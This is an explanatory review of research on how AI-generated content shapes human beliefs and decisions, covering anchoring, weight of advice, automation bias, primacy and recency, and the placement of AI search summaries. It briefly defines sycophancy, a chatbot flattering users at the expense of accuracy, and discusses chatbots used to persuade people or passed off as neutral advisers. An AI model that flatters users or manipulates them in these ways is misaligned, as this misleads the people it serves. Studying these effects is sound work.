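# How AI-generated content influences human beliefs and decisions: anchoring, order effects, priming and manipulation

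## What counts as influence, and how experiments measure it

AI-generated content is text, summaries, suggestions or recommendations that an AI system produces and a person sees. Most of it comes from language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text. A chatbot is a language model that people use in conversation. The content influences someone when their beliefs, preferences or actions differ from what they would have been without it. Psychologists studied this sort of influence in advertising, courtrooms and opinion polls long before chatbots existed, and they supplied most of the vocabulary, including anchoring, priming and framing. In newer experiments, researchers show AI-generated content to some people, withhold it from others and compare the two groups.

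People can change their minds for good reasons, as when someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds learns from a chatbot that they do not. Calling a change of mind a mistake requires a standard to judge it by, such as a known right answer or evidence that the person had and ignored. Many experiments have no such standard because they ask about opinions, so a shift shows only that the content had an effect. Zakary Tormala, a marketing professor who tested how people respond to arguments labelled as AI-written, similarly said in an interview for *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) that the reaction may be good or bad, depending on the information.

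It also matters how the influence comes about. If a search engine's summary about raw milk dwells on infections only because its sources did, and a reader then gives up raw milk, the influence is incidental, meaning that no one designed the content to produce that change. If a campaign group sets up a chatbot to talk people out of raw milk, that is persuasion, which is any attempt to change someone's mind, open or hidden, honest or dishonest. Manipulation can be provisionally defined as influence that works by hiding its purpose, deceiving, or exploiting a weakness in judgement. The campaign group manipulates people if it passes its chatbot off as a neutral nutrition adviser. Accounts of manipulation differ, including over whether it has to be intended. The size of the effect does not distinguish these cases, because all of them could put the same number of people off raw milk.

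### Where people meet AI-generated content

AI-generated content reaches the most people through search. Google says its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach more than 2.5 billion users a month (Exame, *Gemini encosta no ChatGPT com 950 milhões de usuários*, 2026). In a survey of 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 60% said they read AI summaries in search results and 30% said they did not. The other 10% were not sure, so some people may be reading these summaries without realizing they are AI-generated.

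About half of the same sample used chatbots, and roughly a quarter did so daily, mostly to look things up or do tasks at work. Fewer people use them for news. The figure was 13% in the Pew survey, and the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% did so weekly across the countries it covered, up from 7% a year earlier. A third of those news users had asked a chatbot how reliable a news source was, so chatbot answers can also affect how people judge what they read elsewhere.

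People also encounter AI-generated content while they write, as mid-sentence completions, ready-made replies or whole drafts. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a dataset of almost a million ChatGPT conversations in which help with text was the most common kind of request. AI systems also recommend things such as a hotel, a diagnosis or an asking price, and the person decides whether to accept the recommendation. Some recommendations will serve advertisers' interests, since Google plans to include sponsored ones in its AI-generated answers, according to Business Today's *Google's Search growth slips to 12%*.

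AI influence is hardest to see in posts and pages whose authors don't disclose that AI wrote them. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable web pages (those that automated collection programs can reach) contained text that AI had generated or edited, after correcting for detection software's errors. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, mostly small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6% on the best connected, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The overall figure therefore probably overstates how much AI text an ordinary reader comes across. Figures for social media are older and more limited. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that machines wrote about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024, whether or not the accounts concealed it.

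### Beliefs, attitudes, intentions and decisions

Researchers measure influence on four kinds of outcome. A factual belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that raw milk helps people digest lactose, and it is the only one of the four that can be true or false. An attitude is an evaluation, such as that drinking raw milk is wise or foolish. A stated intention is what the person says they will do, and an actual decision is what they do, such as buying the bottle or leaving it on the shelf.

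Beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behavior can change separately. A person can accept a new fact about raw milk and still dislike it for other reasons. Stating an intention is easy, but acting on it takes money and effort and has to overcome habit. People also sometimes act without changing their minds, because someone prompted them to do something they already approved of.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, measured several of these outcomes together. They showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results on a disputed health topic, with or without an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.375 of a point on a six-point scale, but the shifts in stated intentions (0.146) and support for related policies (0.063) were not distinguishable from chance.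 Summaries that stressed harms moved all three outcomes by between 0.34 and 0.40 of a point. An attitude result would therefore have been a fair guide to the other two outcomes only for summaries that stressed harms.

The gap between opinion and action looks wider in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to urge UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, by entering their name and email address on a website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in a first experiment with 8,000 participants and by 19.7 points in a second with 9,950. But the chatbot versions that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions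 and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, neither distinguishable from zero. Of the eight strategies, instructing the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for winning signatures.

A likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from participants who already supported it and needed prompting more than persuasion.

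Each correlation rests on only eight or 15 data points, and the eight strategies produced similar numbers of signatures, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate link. The correlations also compare versions of the chatbot, not individuals, so they don't rule out that people whose opinions moved were more likely to sign. They are still evidence against assuming that the chatbots that change attitudes most also change behaviour most.

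### The biases by name

Several patterns of judgement come up again and again in this research.

- Anchoring is the pull of a value seen beforehand on a later estimate: a buyer who has seen a flat advertised at £400,000 values it higher than one who saw £300,000.
- The primacy effect is the greater influence of information that a person meets first, as when a candidate's opening answer colours how the panel hears the rest of the interview.
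- The recency effect is the greater influence of information that a person meets last, as when a diner judges the whole meal by the dessert.
- Priming happens when exposure to a word or idea makes related thoughts or responses more likely soon afterwards, without giving a reason for them: after a chat about the seaside, someone asked to name a bird says "gull".
- Framing is a choice of emphasis or wording that changes the impression while the facts may stay the same, as with yoghurt that is "90% fat-free" or "10% fat".
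- Automation bias is following an automated recommendation when other available information shows it to be wrong, like a driver who follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign.
- Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, for example when a chatbot praises a business plan whose sums do not add up.

Unlike the other effects, sycophancy is a trait of the AI system rather than the reader. Usage of these terms also varies. Xu and colleagues apply "anchoring" to any over-reliance on the first piece of information, which makes it hard to distinguish from primacy. Reserving the word for over-reliance on a value, such as a price or a score, keeps the two distinct.

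### The standard experiment

Asking people whether something influenced them does not work well. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), for instance, cites research in which participants seldom detected manipulative turns in a chatbot conversation. Comparing AI users with non-users is little better, because the groups differ in other ways. In the Pew survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults, so a difference in opinion between users and non-users might be due to age.

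Random assignment deals with this. In the petition experiments, a computer randomly assigned people either to talk to a persuasive chatbot or to join a control group, which talked to a chatbot about a neutral subject such as recycling. The groups therefore differed in age, politics and everything else only by chance, and in samples of thousands such differences are small. Spending seven minutes with a chatbot, or answering the same question twice, might change people's answers on its own, but both groups did these things, so comparing the groups cancels out those effects.

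Participants rated their support for the petition before and after the conversation, so researchers could compare each person with their own starting point, which removes much of the noise. Xu and colleagues measured attitudes only afterwards and relied on random assignment to even out the starting points. This gives a sound estimate of the average effect, but usually takes more participants to reach the same precision. Dropout can also distort the results. If people who dislike the chatbot's case leave halfway, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it is. In the petition experiments, 4.0% and 2.9% of participants left after assignment, with no sign that particular models or strategies caused them to leave.

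What an experiment measures depends on what its control group sees. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the control group saw the same search results without the summary. The summary contained nothing beyond those results, so the comparison isolates the effect of summarising with a slant. In the work that Walsh describes, Robb Willer's team gave some participants a policy message written by AI, others one written by a person, and a control group something unrelated. The AI messages shifted opinion slightly compared with the control group, and about as much as the human messages did.

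The last safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers file a dated public plan of their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting data. Without such a plan, a team that measures six outcomes in several subgroups can nearly always find an apparent effect and present it as the one it had predicted. In the first petition experiment, the researchers found no link between attitudes and signatures, but that analysis was exploratory. They then preregistered the test for the second experiment and got the same result, which makes the finding much more credible.

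### Reading the size of an effect

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardised effect, d:

d = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. If AI-generated content shifts answers by an average of 5 points on a 0–100 scale, and the standard deviation is 25, then d = 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the AI content then scores higher than about 58% of the control group. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The same 5-point shift would give d = 0.5 if the standard deviation were 10, so a large d can result from answers that vary little as well as from a large shift. d also doesn't distinguish between everyone moving 5 points and one person in ten moving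 50.

On this measure, the benefit-framed summaries of Xu and colleagues had an effect of 0.25 on attitudes and 0.09 on intentions. The effect on intentions was not significant, which means it was too small for this study to distinguish from zero. Xu and colleagues had planned their sample to detect effects of 0.2 or more, so they could easily have missed a real effect of 0.09.

Researchers usually report effects on decisions in percentage points. In the petition example, 12.8 points means about 13 extra signatures per 100 people. Some researchers also use percentage points for distances on a 0–100 attitude scale, which can mislead readers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way for agreement with policy statements. A 13-point effect in that paper means that average agreement shifted by 13 points on the scale, not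 that 13 people in 100 changed sides.

### Limits that most of these studies share

The first limit is that the participants are mostly paid volunteers from online platforms such as Prolific. In the petition experiments they earned about £12 an hour to talk to a chatbot, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be hard to hold people's attention this way outside a study, where they can leave whenever they like. Payment can also weaken the measured effect, since someone who wants to finish quickly may skim the material and respond less than an interested reader would. A newer worry is that participants use AI themselves. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* cites an estimate that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models for a paid summarising task. The petition experiments had bot checks and attention checks,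 but these may not catch a real person who pastes in a chatbot's answer.

Participants may also guess the purpose of the study. Someone who rates a policy, hears it defended for a quarter of an hour and then rates it again can work out which answer the researchers expect, and may give it. The neutral control conversation does not fix this, because it gives the control group no such expectation to meet. Measuring actions with real consequences for participants helps. A signature under one's own name, for example, is harder to attribute to politeness than a rating. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also argue that an effect still present months later is difficult to explain as an attempt to please. That is a fair argument about the part of the effect that lasts, but it does not show how much of the immediate effect was compliance.

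The lasting part of an effect can be small. Most studies measure effects within minutes of exposure; the median participant in Xu and colleagues' study finished in four and a half minutes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after the conversations. The AI effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). In a separate experiment, where a chatbot had raised charitable donations, they detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Single-session studies may also underestimate influence. Someone who reads AI summaries every day sees the next one before the effect of the last has worn off, and an experiment with one exposure cannot measure how such effects add up.

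## Anchoring on an AI recommendation

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Before answering, each participant watched a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, and said whether the true figure was above or below that number. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

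Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, points out that the wheel matters because nobody can reasonably think its number was chosen for a reason. If someone instead asks whether Elvis Presley died before or after the age of 75, the listener may suspect that they had a reason for choosing 75.

The anchoring index expresses the size of the pull. It divides the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between their anchors:

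anchoring index = (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) credits the index to a 1995 paper by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman, and *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes their method. Jacowitz and Kahneman first asked 53 students to estimate 15 quantities without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers as anchors, so that the numbers were low or high but not absurd. Another 103 students saw an anchor before estimating, and their answers shifted towards it on all 15 questions.

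An AI recommendation is more like the question about Elvis than like the wheel. It can pull a person's estimate toward it simply because they have just seen the number, which is clearly a mistake, or because they think it is probably right, which may be reasonable.

### Why an arbitrary number has any effect

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move towards a figure that seems plausible and stop too early. If so, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), tested this in four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm it. In the two studies that used a visual scale or a choice between two options, they found no anchoring effect. They propose discarding the current version of the model, though they still think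 some account based on adjustment is the most promising.

The main rival explanation is selective recall. Someone who considers whether the figure might be 65% thinks of reasons why it could be high, and those reasons are still in mind when they make their estimate. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) cites a finding consistent with this, in which an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate shifted estimates of its height but had much less influence on estimates of its width. If the number alone caused the shift, it should have affected both similarly. But one of the key results behind selective recall has also failed to replicate, in a 2019 paper by Harris and colleagues that Röseler and colleagues cite. Psychologists are therefore much more certain that anchoring happens than they are about why it happens.

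### Weight of advice

Experiments on AI advice usually measure its pull within one person. The participant makes an estimate, sees the AI's, and then makes a final one. The weight of advice is how far they moved, as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first says 40, the AI says 80 and they settle on 60, the weight is (60 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. Moving away from it, say to 30, gives −0.25. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can hide the true extent of an effect. As with d, a group average of 0.5 might mean that everyone went halfway, or that half the group copied the AI and half ignored it.

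How much weight should the advice get? Suppose that the person and the AI are both right on average and that their errors are independent. The person's errors have a standard deviation of 20, and the AI's have one of 10. If the AI's estimate gets weight w, the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the final error is

(1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²

This is smallest when

w = 20² ÷ (20² + 10²) = 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8

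In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) use the same rule in Bayesian form, weighting each source in proportion to its precision. A weight of 0.8 on the AI reduces the standard deviation of the final error to 8.9. A weight of 0.5 gives 11.2, which is worse than the 10 the person would get by copying the AI. Equal weights are best only when the person and the AI are equally accurate.

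The best weight to give the AI's estimate changes if the assumptions fail. An AI system that always guesses too high deserves less weight. If the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, the person's own estimate adds less information, and with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best weight on the AI's estimate in this example rises to 1. Chatbot users seldom know any of these figures. Outside experiments, they often have no estimate of their own to weigh, because they see the AI's answer first, for example at the top of a search page.

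### How much weight people give

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then learned that either an algorithm or other people had estimated 163 pounds. This estimate was the average of earlier participants' guesses, so both labels were true, and it was only a pound off. People moved further towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. They also asked 119 researchers, most of whom worked on judgement and decision-making, to predict one of the results. The average forecast was the opposite, that people would favour human advice.

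| Study and task | Weight on AI or algorithm | Weight on human advice |
|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues: a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logg and colleagues: next week's chart position of a song | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Logg and colleagues: how attractive one stranger would find another | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Logg and colleagues: a visual estimate, with the source of the advice explained | 0.34 | 0.24 |
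| Liu and Sinchaisri: city forecasts, all rounds fitted together | 0.65 (workplace AI), 0.55 (personal AI) | 0.55 |
| Liu and Sinchaisri: the same forecasts, averaged by participant | 0.38 (workplace AI), 0.41 (personal AI) | 0.44 |

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) found the same preference when participants counted crowds in photographs, especially in difficult pictures. It also tested bad advice, and participants noticed some of it and penalised the algorithm more for it. When the advice was double the true number, they gave it about 0.11 less weight if they thought it came from a crowd of people and more than 0.14 less if they thought it came from an algorithm.

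Liu and Sinchaisri's 2026 results are less clear. In their experiment, 69 people on a university course played a city manager and made forecasts, such as the number of applications for a grant, with advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Participants gave the most weight to the city's AI when all the rounds are fitted together, but slightly more to the human expert when each participant's weights are averaged. The first method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the participant's own forecast, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Every participant also received the three kinds of advice in the same order and on different tasks, so the experiment cannot establish which source people preferred.

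People may also rate an AI adviser highly without following it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions. This may be partly because a donation has no correct answer that an adviser could be good at estimating.

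In estimation tasks, people usually err by giving good advice too little weight. The fourth row of the table comes from an experiment in which Logg and colleagues told 671 participants where the advice came from. The human adviser was one person picked at random, whose advice should get a weight of about 0.5 by the formula above. The algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates, and participants gave its advice a weight of 0.34, though Logg and colleagues argue that they should have adopted its answer outright. In a separate experiment, 70 US national security professionals discounted advice from every source more than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate than lay people's when the advice came from an algorithm.

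### When the recommendation is wrong

People who give an AI's advice too little weight on average can still give it too much when the AI is wrong. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, studied such errors in simulated criminal cases. They based the simulation on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating first and then confirm or modify it. Research cited in the paper found that officials disagreed with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend.

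In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also gave a rating, which matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. One group saw the AI's rating before making their own judgement, and the other saw it afterwards. In the third case, 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong rating judged correctly, compared with 66.2% of those who had not. Correct ratings helped people judge the other two cases. Of those who saw the ratings first, 63.2% got both cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing them.

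In the second experiment, 260 participants rated guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous testimony, so the right verdict was obvious. Wrong AI ratings still had an effect. When the testimony pointed to innocence, people who had seen the AI's wrong rating put guilt at 28.2 on average, compared with 18.1 for people who had not. When it pointed to guilt, the averages were 70.8 for people who had seen the wrong rating and 79.8 for those who had not. Both differences were about half a standard deviation. The benefit of seeing a correct rating first was no longer statistically significant.

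In the first experiment, judging before seeing the AI's rating did not make final decisions significantly more accurate. Accuracy in the group that judged first fell from 66.2% to 43.2% once they saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it. The other group's accuracy at the same step was 34.2%. Only ten of the 74 people who judged first ended with the AI's verdict, while 32 ended with the correct one and 32 chose "medium". Those who chose "medium" seem to have treated the disagreement as a reason for doubt, which looks more like averaging two opinions than like automation bias.

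Medical studies measure automation bias directly by counting how often doctors abandon a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then with an AI system's estimate at least two weeks later.

The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate led them to change a correct first judgement. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own first estimate, and more when time was short. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

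Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight on the AI's figure as anchoring, but their design doesn't rule out another explanation. The experts assessed each image again after the break, and their new estimates would resemble both their earlier ones and the AI's even if they had ignored the AI, because all three depend on the number of tumour cells in the image. Some experts would also have followed a correct first estimate with a wrong second one by chance. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the effect was due to the recommendation.

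*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a far larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

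By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI system for reading lung tissue in which pathologists adopted a harmful error from the AI in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). Much of that difference comes from the AI being rarely wrong. It made errors in only 120 observations, so the 12 harmful adoptions were about one in ten of its errors. A low rate of harm can therefore reflect an accurate AI system as much as vigilant doctors.

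### Bias or reasonable trust?

The radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so they had some reason to trust the eleventh. The same problem affects the best-known attempt to demonstrate anchoring on AI (Rastogi et al., 2022), which Collins examines in detail. The researchers asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to predict whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI model. They told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples that matched this figure. But the model's accuracy on the test questions was about 66%, and the researchers lowered it to 58% by reversing eight of its 36 predictions.

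Rastogi and colleagues expected people with more time to adjust further from the AI's answer. They gave workers between 10 and 25 seconds per question, and those with the most time disagreed more often with the reversed predictions. Collins notes that the result is barely significant and that the study was not preregistered. Anchoring also isn't needed to explain the result, because extra time could simply let people work out their own answers and find reasons to disagree.

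In a second experiment, the researchers withheld from the AI three facts that the workers could see, including how long each student studied. When the AI was wrong, people working without it were more accurate than people who had its help. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence that anchoring bias does harm. Collins replies that the workers were sensibly using what the experimenters had told them. They had no way of knowing which questions the AI got wrong, so they would have had to ignore it completely to avoid any loss of accuracy on those questions.

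A calculation supports him. Suppose that a worker is right 60% of the time alone and that the AI really is right 85% of the time, independently of the worker. On a pass-or-fail question, when they disagree exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the AI is

(0.85 × 0.40) ÷ (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60) ≈ 0.79

Someone who believes the 85% figure should therefore side with the AI in a disagreement unless they have unusually strong evidence against it. With the true figure of 58%, the same calculation gives 0.48, about a coin toss. The mistake was in the accuracy figure, which the experimenters had given the workers.

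The results on the other questions support the same conclusion. When the AI was right, workers with its help did markedly better than those without. The measures that made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations also made them less likely to follow correct ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Anchoring could still have biased workers by leading them to overlook a student's long study hours, which the AI did not know about, even when those hours strongly suggested a pass. Disagreement rates alone cannot show whether this happened.

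Collins goes further and argues that people usually anchor on AI too little. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This supports his view where the AI was better, because people must have overruled it when they shouldn't have. Where the person was better, the cause could instead be too much trust in the AI. The weight of 0.34 that Logg and colleagues found is stronger evidence for his view, because the advice in that study clearly deserved more.

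### Telling anchoring from justified reliance

Researchers can separate the two by telling some participants that a number came from an AI system and letting others watch the same number come from dice or a random-number generator. Any shift toward the number in the random condition is anchoring, because the number carries no information. The additional shift in the AI condition comes from what people believe about the AI. For instance, if the anchoring index were 0.10 with the random number and 0.45 with the AI, the difference of 0.35 would be due to the source.

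*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses this design, presenting identical high and low numbers either as random output or as figures from a reliable reference source. But its subjects are language models, and none of the experiments above ran the comparison on people, which is a serious gap. The wheel had an index of 0.36, about the weight that people gave to algorithms in several of Logg and colleagues' experiments. The two figures come from different tasks, and the people who saw the wheel had not already made an estimate. Even so, a weight of that size is not enough to show that people judged the advice to be good.

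Alternatively, researchers could measure how accurate people are on their own, tell them truthfully how accurate the AI is, and calculate the right weight from the formula. People who gave the AI's recommendation more weight than that would be relying on it too much, whatever the cause. Giving it less weight would not rule out anchoring, because distrust of the AI could more than offset the anchoring effect.

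Telling participants the AI's accuracy once may not be enough. They may also need to see whether its answers turn out to be right. In the conversational experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their trust to an assistant's reliability when they received feedback on the correct answers, but not when they had to judge it from the conversation alone. Outside the laboratory, that feedback is often missing or late. Someone who asks a chatbot what their flat is worth may not find out how accurate the estimate was until they sell the flat.

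## Order of presentation: primacy and recency

An anchor is a single value, but people usually judge from several pieces of information, and the order in which they read them can also affect their judgment. Someone choosing a camera might read an AI summary of the reviews before the reviews themselves, at the top of the product page, or after them, by asking a chatbot just before paying. If the summary and the reviews disagree, a primacy effect gives more weight to whichever the shopper read first, and a recency effect to whichever they read last.

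An ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion in either order, at least if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the shopper thinks the camera is as likely to be good as bad, so the odds are 1 to 1. One review is four times as likely if the camera is good, and another is four times as likely if it is bad. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 4 for the favorable review and divides them by 4 for the unfavorable one, so the odds end at 1 to 1 whichever review comes first. Giving later information more weight can still make sense when the world changes. For example, last week's review of an app is a better guide to the current version than last year's.

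Psychologists have found both primacy and recency effects. In 1925 Frederick Hansen Lund gave college students a document on one side of a controversial issue and then a document on the other side. The first had more influence, whichever side it took. In 1950 Cromwell found that the second had more influence. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* describes a common design in later experiments, in which a cause makes an effect more likely during the first half of the session and less likely during the second, so that the average relation is zero. Participants who conclude that the cause promotes the effect have given the first half more weight.

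In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell found that timing can determine whether a primacy or recency effect occurs. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes how they edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer to put the plaintiff's whole case in one block and the other side's in another. People who heard the blocks back to back and judged immediately showed no order effect. When people judged a week after hearing both, the side they heard first had an advantage. When they heard the blocks a week apart and judged right after the second, the side they heard second had an advantage.

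Forgetting explains the recency effect well, since after a week people have forgotten much of the first case but still remember the second. It explains the primacy effect less well, because people who heard both cases on the same day should have forgotten similar amounts of each. The first case may instead have influenced how they interpreted the second.

### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a more exact account, the belief-adjustment model. In it, a person's current belief acts as an anchor, and each new piece of evidence adjusts it. The belief is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and the size of the adjustment depends on where the belief already stands:

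after positive evidence: new belief = old belief + sensitivity × (1 − old belief) × strength

after negative evidence: new belief = old belief − sensitivity × old belief × strength

Under the contrast rule, bad news lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and good news raises a weak belief more than a strong one. For example, a shopper might start with a belief of 0.5 that a camera is good and a sensitivity of 0.5, then read one positive and one negative review, each with a strength of 0.6.

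If the positive review comes first, the belief rises to

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.65

and the negative review then lowers it to

0.65 − 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.455

If the negative review comes first, the belief falls to 0.35 and then rises to 0.35 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.35) × 0.6 = 0.545. The last review has more influence in both orders. The two final beliefs differ by 0.09, the product of the two reviews' weights, (0.5 × 0.6) × (0.5 × 0.6). This gap would be the same from any starting point. With milder reviews, of strength 0.2, it would be 0.01.

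Two positive reviews lead to the same final belief in either order. If the first has a strength of 0.6 and the second 0.2, the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to 0.685. In the reverse order, it rises to 0.55 and then to 0.685. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) lists strong recency for conflicting information and no order effect for consistent information among the model's predictions.

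These predictions apply when people update their beliefs after each item. If they judge only once, at the end, the model assumes they start from the first item and make a single adjustment for everything after it. A short series of simple items then produces primacy. When the items are complex, people tend to update after each one anyway, which produces recency. In long series, the model predicts a shift towards primacy because people become less responsive to new information as they go on.

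Experiments on the step-by-step case have mostly supported the model. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence conflicted and a larger effect when the conflicting items were further apart, as the formula implies. Training designed to help people understand the task did not remove the recency effect. In three experiments for *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants practised classifying planes as hostile or commercial from two clues, a route and an identification signal, and saw how often each clue was right. Even after this practice, order affected their beliefs, broadly as the model predicts.

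Recency may have another cause. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* considers people who give too little weight to what they already believe whenever they update, so older evidence loses influence with each step. Such people would show an order effect even when all the evidence points the same way, because a strong item would count for more at the end than at the beginning. Under the contrast rule, that could not happen.

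The model's prediction for a particular task can also be unclear. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* discusses this problem for a game in which players pumped up balloons and risked bursting them. The players might have revised their beliefs with every pump, judged from the whole series or switched between the two. People reading a web page could do any of these, which makes it harder to predict how the position of an AI summary will affect them.

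### AI summaries on a search page

Xu and colleagues tested position directly by placing an AI summary at either the top or the middle of mock search results. Compared with no summary, seeing one moved attitudes towards its stance, with d about 0.25 for summaries that stressed benefits and −0.27 for those that stressed harms. Moving the summary from the middle to the top produced a further, smaller shift in attitudes but had no significant effect on intentions or support for policies.

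| Summary and outcome | Extra shift when the summary was at the top, in points | d |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits: attitudes | 0.145 | 0.10 |
| Harms: attitudes | −0.255 | −0.17 |
| Benefits: intentions | 0.123 | 0.08 |
| Harms: intentions | −0.172 | −0.11 |
| Benefits: policy support | −0.025 | −0.02 |
| Harms: policy support | −0.102 | −0.07 |

Only the attitude result for harms was statistically significant on its own. The difference between the attitude results for warnings and praise could easily be due to chance, so the study does not show that position matters for one and not the other. The estimates for intentions were in the same direction as those for attitudes, so position may have had an effect on intentions that was too small for the study to detect.

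Most summaries in the middle of the page also seem to have shifted attitudes. If the overall effect of a summary is the average of its effects at the two positions, a summary of benefits shifted attitudes by about 0.45 of a point at the top and 0.30 in the middle, and a summary of harms shifted them by about 0.53 and 0.27. A search company that moved its summaries from the top of the page to the middle would therefore reduce their influence on attitudes by perhaps a third to a half.

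Xu and colleagues had predicted the difference from anchoring and primacy, but a simpler explanation is that more people read the top of a page than the middle. Suppose a summary shifts everyone who reads it by half a point, wherever it appears on the page. If everyone reads it at the top but only half the participants read it in the middle, the average shifts would be 0.5 and 0.25 points, close to the estimates for harms, without anyone giving extra weight to what they read first.

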